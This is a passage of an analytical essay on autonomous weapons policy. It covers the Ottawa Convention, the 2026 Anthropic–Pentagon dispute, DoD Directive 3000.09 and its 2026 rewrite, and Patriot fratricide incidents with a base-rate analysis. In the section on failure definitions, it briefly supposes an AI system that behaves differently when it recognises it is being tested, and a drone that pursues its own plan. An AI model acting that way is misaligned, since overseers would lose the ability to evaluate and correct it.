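Landmines are a good test of whether strict rules on a weapon depend on its having agency. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and nobody chooses who that will be. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and then agreed to ban them in the Ottawa Convention of 1997.

The convention bans mines that explode because a person comes near or touches them, but not mines designed for vehicles or directional charges that a soldier fires by hand after seeing who is there. All these devices understand equally little. That states banned the person-triggered mines but not the hand-fired charges suggests they cared about how much human choice remained between laying a device and killing someone.

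Countries outside the ban can still be subject to strict rules under an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either fence, mark and monitor the area or use mines that self-destruct and have a backup that disarms them if they don't. No more than one in ten of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with the backup, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. These are limits on area, time and reliability, much like those the ICRC wants for newer weapons.

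Support for the ban has recently weakened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine has also moved to leave, but under the convention a country's withdrawal can't take effect while it is at war. These governments decided that the military need now outweighed the danger. None of them argued that mines had become better at recognising civilians, so how strict the rules are doesn't depend only on what a weapon can understand.

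Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon whose AI sensor detects movement and fires automatically. If movement alone triggers it, the weapon works on much the same principle as a landmine, but with a longer range.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic made a version of this argument about its own product in early 2026. It had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, under contracts that had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

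Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for two reasons. Today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on for the critical judgement that trained troops show. The second reason resembles the mission command argument, but Amodei doesn't claim that Claude has no goals or understands nothing. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Unlike Asaro's objection, this one can stop applying as the models and safeguards improve.

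Anthropic also had a more ordinary worry about testing. According to Defense One (2026), one company official was mainly concerned that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also didn't know how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the January raid into Venezuela. This made it harder to judge whether Claude was fit for a particular use, since the Pentagon, which knew the mission, had not built the model. A contract clause on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover the problem, because a target list is decision support.

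The Pentagon's case was about competition and authority. According to CNAS (2026), it believes it needs the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an undersecretary, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". The accusation is exaggerated, but it is reasonable to ask why a contractor should decide how an elected government fights. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and claims only the right to refuse to supply a product for uses it isn't fit for.

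"Any lawful use" is also a looser standard than it sounds. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A promise to stay within the law therefore leaves most questions about testing open.

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the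 government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court based its decision on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

### The safety engineer's case

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that military AI should meet the same standards of proof as other safety-critical and defence systems. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power set a tolerable level of risk and then require evidence that a system stays below it. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have replaced these methods with their own vaguer ones and used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk.

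Safety engineers don't treat a lack of agency as a reason to relax their standards. They demand this proof for valves and flight software, which nobody thinks have intentions.

The proof is hard to supply because it takes so many trials. If a system makes a serious error with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need that chance to be under 5 per cent when *p* is 0.001, which takes about 3,000 trials with no serious error. The trials must also resemble real use. A good record on a desert range is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a city, and a new version of the model may behave differently enough that the testers have to start again.

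The failure rate of a general-purpose language model is especially hard to measure because the model has many uses, so its maker can't easily say which conditions the 3,000 trials should represent. Officers who use it for one well-defined task have a better chance of finding out how often it fails, as long as nobody later uses it for a different task.

### Shells, missiles and fearless machines

One objection is that artillery shells understand nothing, yet armies use them lawfully every day. Missiles don't understand anything either, even those that select among the objects in front of them. If a lack of understanding were enough to forbid a weapon, nearly all weapons would be forbidden.

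Lack of understanding alone doesn't justify a general ban on weapons, and few critics argue that it does. It becomes a problem when users leave a machine a decision that needs understanding. An artillery shell makes no such decision, because a gunner picks the place and time and the shell arrives before much can change. The ICRC itself notes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. But a drone looking for "military vehicles" in a town has to make a decision that needs understanding every time a pickup truck drives past.

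The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood offers a more careful defence in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Wood argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all, and that being able to explain a system's decisions helps its designers far more than the people who deploy it, who need above all to know how to work with it. By the same reasoning, a weapon may not need anyone to watch it live. If crews know from thorough testing how a missile behaves against ships in open water, live monitoring may add very little, and an enemy can jam the link it requires.

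That argument is convincing for the missile at sea but weaker over a town, because even a crew that understands the weapon perfectly doesn't know who has just turned into the street. There the crew still needs a live link or a much smaller target area.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do because of what they lack. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge. It doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them.

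Arkin makes a good point, and his reason for trusting the machine more is its lack of agency. Soldiers do commit crimes out of rage and panic, and a shell-shocked nineteen-year-old may judge proportionality poorly. But the governor can apply only the rules that somebody has managed to write down, and it depends on sensors to establish the facts. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the absence of rage and panic won't protect the farmer. Arkin has also supported a moratorium until such systems meet the standard, so even his optimistic argument is not a case for fielding them early.

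The ICRC replies that because people use the weapons either way, the comparison should be between people who choose specific targets and people who let a weapon find them, not between humans and machines. That is a fairer comparison, but the ICRC also asserts that autonomous weapons make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, whatever the task. This may be false for some tasks. A weapon that waits for a clear match could hit fewer bystanders than a frightened crew with a poor camera feed, though only trials in comparable conditions could show it. The ICRC also points out that people sometimes hold fire even when the law would let them shoot. A machine that feels no fear also feels no mercy, so it would hold fire in those cases only if someone had written that restraint into its rules.

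### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's 25 June report, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Current practice, by contrast, keeps a human "in the loop".

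Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will supervise strikes the AI initiates, with a few seconds to veto them. The quoted phrase is broader, since an "action" could be a strike or sending a drone for a closer look. As of September, the Pentagon had not published the new version, and the 2018 edition was still the only public one. The new version reportedly warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

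The revision's stated aim is to "increase the tempo of operations", which was already high. During the war with Iran, retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. That averages one potential target every 86 seconds around the clock, though many teams presumably shared the work.

Under mission command, the Army encourages subordinates to act first and report afterwards, but only if they have shown that they understand what their commander wants. Giving an AI system the same permission would require either evidence that it doesn't need that understanding or limits tight enough that its lack of understanding doesn't matter.

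A change of doctrine can make a weapon autonomous without any new hardware. The ICRC warned in 2021 that many remote-controlled systems could already find and track targets by themselves, and that a software upgrade "or even just a change of doctrine" would let them fire without a human operator. By 2026, some weapons could operate fully autonomously and counted as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

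## What does Pentagon Directive 3000.09 base its requirements on?

American officials use the definitions in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023. The Pentagon had to decide which weapons deserve the most scrutiny and turn its reasons into criteria that an engineer or procurement officer could apply. If it had thought a machine's agency mattered, the directive would probably include a criterion about it.

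Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators find a weapon's controls easy to understand and that commanders know the system's limits. The intentions it refers to are those of commanders and operators. Nobody who applies the directive has to find out whether the weapon itself has goals or understands its orders.

The directive sets conditions on a weapon's development and use that depend mainly on what could go wrong and on how much a person decides before the weapon strikes. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

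### What counts as a failure

The directive aims in part to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its glossary defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or as the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, equipment malfunctions, coding errors, weakened radio links and unanticipated battlefield situations. An enemy can also cause failures by hacking the system, tampering with its supply chain, jamming it, feeding it false signals or setting out decoys.

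None of these causes requires a machine with purposes of its own, though the definition would also cover a machine that had them. A drone that formed its own plan and flew off to pursue it would be failing to perform as intended, just like a drone with a faulty compass. People who disagree about machine agency can therefore use the same definition. They might still disagree about the remedy, because ordinary trials are a good way to find a faulty compass but a poor way to catch a system that behaves differently when it recognises a trial.

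An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that the weapon's users "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so a missile that hits its intended target, a truck, can still cause an unintended engagement by destroying the clinic next door.

In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That is reasonable, since the safest weapon would be one that never fires. But the directive doesn't give a number for "acceptable", and testers can't work out how many trials without a failure they need until someone sets a threshold. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing such thresholds.

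### Conditions on every weapon

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has deliberately left the phrase vague.

According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive's language on judgment as not requiring manual control. On this reading, a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

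The defence of flexibility is fair, since an air-defence crew with seconds to react can't examine each target as carefully as a crew hunting trucks near a town should. But an official in a hurry can call almost any amount of judgment "appropriate", and critics have no standard they can use to prove the official wrong.

The testing requirements are more definite. Every weapon the directive covers must go through hardware and software checks and then realistic trials, however the Pentagon buys it. The trials must give confidence that the weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy and finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't finish within those limits, it must break off or get new instructions from an operator. A drone with no antenna, like the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, couldn't receive new instructions, so it could only break off.

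Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed and that comes from the way parts interact. Suppose engineers program two drones to approach the same target and also to keep well apart. Each follows its instructions, and they circle the target until their batteries run out. To find behaviour they haven't thought of, testers can vary the weather, the number of drones and the enemy's tactics.

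Testing will miss some unexpected behavior, and the directive provides for that. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must confirm that programmers could quickly correct "any unintended system behaviors" that appear later. Somebody must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data or the way crews use it, and later software changes require new tests. These duties fit poorly with Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new AI models, at least for models that become part of a weapon.

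Weapons that use AI must also follow five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. "Reliable" requires "explicit, well-defined uses", which a general-purpose language model lacks until an office writes them down. "Governable" most directly addresses the fear of losing control of a machine. It requires engineers to build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This applies whatever the cause of the behaviour, so an operator needs the same off switch for a drone with a corrupted map as for one with a will of its own.

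On a plain reading, an attack drone that nobody can contact after launch would have trouble meeting this principle. Its makers could reply that its onboard software can cancel the attack. That would help when the software detects a problem, but the worst errors are often those it doesn't detect.

### One drone in two categories

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does too, but an operator can intervene and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

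A semi-autonomous weapon can have sophisticated software. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time its shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could identify and prioritise targets by onboard vision, even after losing their radio link. According to Just Security, operators still chose the target groups on their screens, which would make the drones semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous, though it probably understands no more than the newer drones do.

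For some missiles, the category depends on how the crew fires them. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets they picked. The same missile may not qualify if the crew fires it carelessly into a crowded area.

Suppose a company offers the Army an attack drone whose software recognises tanks. The Army plans to have an operator select a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance crew has found in a valley, and the drone will then fly there and strike. To find out whether it needs senior review, an official can use the directive's flow chart, which contains four questions. A yes to any of them sends the drone to the ordinary purchasing process:

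- Is it only for semi-autonomous use, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?
- Does it defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) while an operator supervises?
- Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel while an operator supervises?
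- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

The directive's glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so the drone is semi-autonomous and no senior official has to review it.

Now suppose the Army wants to send the same drone over a whole district to destroy any tank of a given model. According to the glossary, a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", is not a specific target group. The operator therefore has not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous. Because it also has no earlier approval, attacks instead of defending, and carries a lethal warhead, it needs senior review.

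The code is identical in both cases, so the software has the same ability to recognise tanks and the same limited understanding of them. The cases differ in how much a person knows about the tanks before the drone attacks. The operator who selected the formation knew roughly where the tanks were and had good reason to think they were the enemy's. An officer who names a tank model doesn't know how many such tanks the drone will find or what will be beside them. The tanks may not even be the enemy's, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the T-72.

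The same rules produce the following results for other uses:

| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone strikes a tank formation that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same drone searches for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| It searches in the same way, but an operator can stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| A crewed ship's gun shoots down a volley of missiles while a sailor supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
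| A device automatically jams hostile drones | Autonomous | No |

The ship's gun is autonomous and lethal, but it is exempt from review because it defends a crewed ship, targets objects, and has a person supervising it. Those are sensible reasons to worry less. However, limiting targets to "materiel" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an aircraft counts as materiel even with people aboard.

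The rules apply to commanders as well as buyers. A commander who receives the drone for use against selected formations may not send it to hunt for a particular model of tank without specific approval, even if doing so only requires changing a setting. If the drone's makers intend it for both uses from the start, it needs senior review before the Army can field it.

The boundary is blurred in places. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the drones may look for them one by one. If they may, they are doing much the same thing as the autonomous drone in the example above, but otherwise an enemy can defeat a semi-autonomous weapon by scattering. A limit on how far and how long the drones may search would help, but the definition contains none.

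The categories are also only a rough guide to danger. A drone aimed at a formation selected by an operator on a road full of refugees may threaten more civilians than a drone searching an empty desert for one model of tank, yet only the desert drone needs senior review. The first drone still needs testing and a legal review, and its operators must follow the law of war.

### Who signs, and how a weapon can skip review

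A weapon that requires senior review must get approval from three officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are among the three both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

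Before development, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design allows human judgment, confines attacks to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to "non-targets". They also check that plans for testing exist. Before fielding, they need evidence from trials, a finished legal review, trained operators and a system for monitoring the weapon in use. The amount of evidence needed depends on "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". In this respect the directive resembles the safety engineering that Khlaaf and West recommend. It also refers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety.

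An approval covers only the weapon and uses that officials examined. The weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to put it outside that approval. An autonomous drone approved to hunt tanks in a desert would probably need new reviews before it hunted trucks in a city.

None of this works unless the Pentagon learns that a weapon needs review. Programs must document why a weapon is exempt, but a joint working group advises on exemptions only when a military service or agency requests it. A service that is short of time has a reason to describe its new drone as semi-autonomous to avoid review. "Fielding" also excludes experiments but includes prototypes in operational use. This distinction will matter if Hegseth's continuous experiments in the field involve weapons.

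If the military need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so the directive still requires trials for an urgent weapon. But waiving the reviews removes the step in which a senior official checks that the trials were adequate. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive the trials as well, because the directive is not a statute.

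Congress has gradually demanded more information about the directive and the weapons it covers. Basumallik and colleagues trace these demands through three annual defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the newest requirement, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. It must describe the weapon, give its reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

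The duty also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by rewriting the policy. But 30 days is a long time in a war. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the law doesn't require an update when the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond the period it first estimated.

Outsiders learn much less, because the directive does not require the US Department of Defense to publish which weapons it has reviewed, approved or rejected. The department nevertheless called itself a "transparent global leader" in this field when it announced the 2023 version. Just Security found no report that the United States deploys fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, and no direct Pentagon statement that it doesn't. This secrecy makes it harder to accept that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. People could tolerate a flexible standard if they saw how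 officials applied it to real weapons. Publishing a few decisions, with the sensitive details removed, would probably clarify the standard more than another definition would.

There is also some reason to doubt that projects always follow the written rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials said that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

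### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It also excludes unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually.

The directive explicitly exempts all mines, although a landmine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon almost perfectly. Autonomy, the property in the directive's title, is therefore not enough to bring a weapon under the directive.

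The directive has excluded cyber capabilities since 2012. Horowitz said that other policies already governed them and that the department saw no need for another requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That answer is harder to accept now, because language-model agents, which can score high on all four of Chan's measures of agency, do most of their work in software. If one of them broke into an enemy network and shut down a power station, the directive would not apply, no matter how few instructions the agent had received.

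The gaps can also combine. An unarmed drone with AI on board might find a column of vehicles and send the column's position to an artillery battery that fires ordinary shells. The directive covers neither the drone nor the shells.

Decision-support software is probably the directive's most important omission. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets. The directive applies to weapon systems that perform these functions, but presumably not to a separate program that performs them on a headquarters computer, even though that program may influence far more strikes than any single weapon.

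The definition of an unintended engagement has a related weakness, because a policy that measures failure against the commander's intentions can miss errors that shaped those intentions. Suppose a program misidentifies a school as a barracks, an officer accepts the recommendation, and the missile works as designed and hits the school. An investigator might reasonably conclude that this was not an unintended engagement, since the officer intended to strike that building.

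The Pentagon's AI principles apply to its AI capabilities generally, so they cover ranking software too. A practical objection to sending every such program through the senior reviews is that three busy officials would soon be approving logistics tools and map layers. A narrower requirement could cover only software that proposes targets for lethal strikes. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to settle where AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps belong, and it warns that autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects sensors, planners and weapons. A rule about individual weapons would then miss much of that autonomy.

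### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which supports both looser and stricter rules. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure, through testing and other measures, that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

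The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. This definition doesn't require anyone to foresee what the system will do or to correct it in time. A commander who can watch a strike on a screen and change the settings afterwards would arguably meet it.

Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Of the requirements in these documents, it comes closest to attributing goals to a machine, but people set the objectives, so someone with a low estimate of machine agency can accept the definition. The definition also implies that shaping a system's behaviour takes work, which would be odd if tools simply did what their users wanted.

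Trump also wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the government seems at least as worried about disobedient suppliers as about disobedient software.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth against a hasty rewrite in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Such a country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary that knew this would have a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

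This argument for strictness is just as strong if the machine has no agency, because only the adversary has a plan. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and set a deadline of 26 June. In one, he asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire resulting from recommendations by decision-support systems, which the present directive does not cover.

Congress began writing its own rules at about the same time. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would forbid the military from using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft keeps the undefined word "appropriate", but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons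 Rules*, reports that the committee added concrete conditions. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control, and must receive enough data to monitor it. The military must also keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

These conditions partly address the complaint about vagueness. An inspector can check whether a drone has a working abort command or whether its targeting records exist much more easily than whether judgment was "appropriate". The conditions don't settle how much time a supervisor needs or how many drones one person can sensibly watch.

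The draft would also turn the senior reviews into law, so Hegseth's board could not waive them. Basumallik and colleagues note, though, that the Senate text doesn't address the directive's own waiver for urgent need, which may or may not survive. The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

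The Pentagon's office for operational testing would do much of the checking. Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the stricter rules and accepted the cut, the office would have to gather more evidence with far fewer people.

The House Armed Services Committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones. That phrase is broad enough to include software that plans operations or recommends targets, though the Pentagon would have considerable freedom to interpret it.

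The President's 90 days ended on 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from that week, treated the update as still to come, and no revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. A vote to begin debate on the Senate version of the defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). No agreed final text with the provisions on autonomous weapons appears to be available.

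The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the new command wanted to send a drone to attack any tank of a given model, the 2023 directive would still require two senior reviews or a waiver.

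## Why have air-defence weapons without understanding hit the wrong targets?

Since the 1980s, crews have used air-defence weapons of the kind that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. They have shot down friendly aircraft several times and an airliner once. Official investigators have explained in unusual detail how this happened.

These systems are far simpler than the AI models of 2026, and nobody thinks a radar computer from the 1980s has its own purposes. They are therefore a good test of the claim that a mere tool stays under control.

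### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew in a control station oversees the launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

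The batteries in that war were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

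The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They checked it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but they got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they fired.

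The board found many contributory factors. Programmers had set very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types in the world and not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. The Army had also trained the battery crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

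American investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the screen to stop a launch. No official investigation of this case appears to be public, so outsiders don't know how the software classified the F-16 or how long anyone would have had to override it.

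On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had already put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired.

That day the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and with no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to White's jet.

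The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary in which US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. In that account, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. People therefore decided to shoot but were wrong about the target, whereas in Hawley's account the officer in charge hadn't yet decided to shoot. Neither account gives the exact number of seconds the operators had.

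Hawley's version is probably more accurate about the cause, because a false track would explain how trained operators confused a jet with something much faster, which Central Command's summary doesn't explain. Central Command also said that nobody deserved discipline, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Both could be true, since a board's recommendation isn't binding.

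### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the invasion. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and no Iraqi missile harmed coalition forces. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile the Patriots engaged.

That ratio creates a problem for any classifier, however good. Let M mean that an object is a missile and A that the system raises a missile alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

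P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose the software recognises every missile and wrongly raises an alarm for only one friendly flight in a thousand. If each flight and each missile counts as one object, P(M) is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.00022. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then 0.00022 / (0.00022 + 0.001 × 0.99978), which is about 0.18. In plain numbers, the crews would get 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. The result depends heavily on how often the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile:

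| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Iraq fired another six missiles that the Patriots ignored because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting all fifteen raises the 18 per cent to about 27, so most alarms would still be false.

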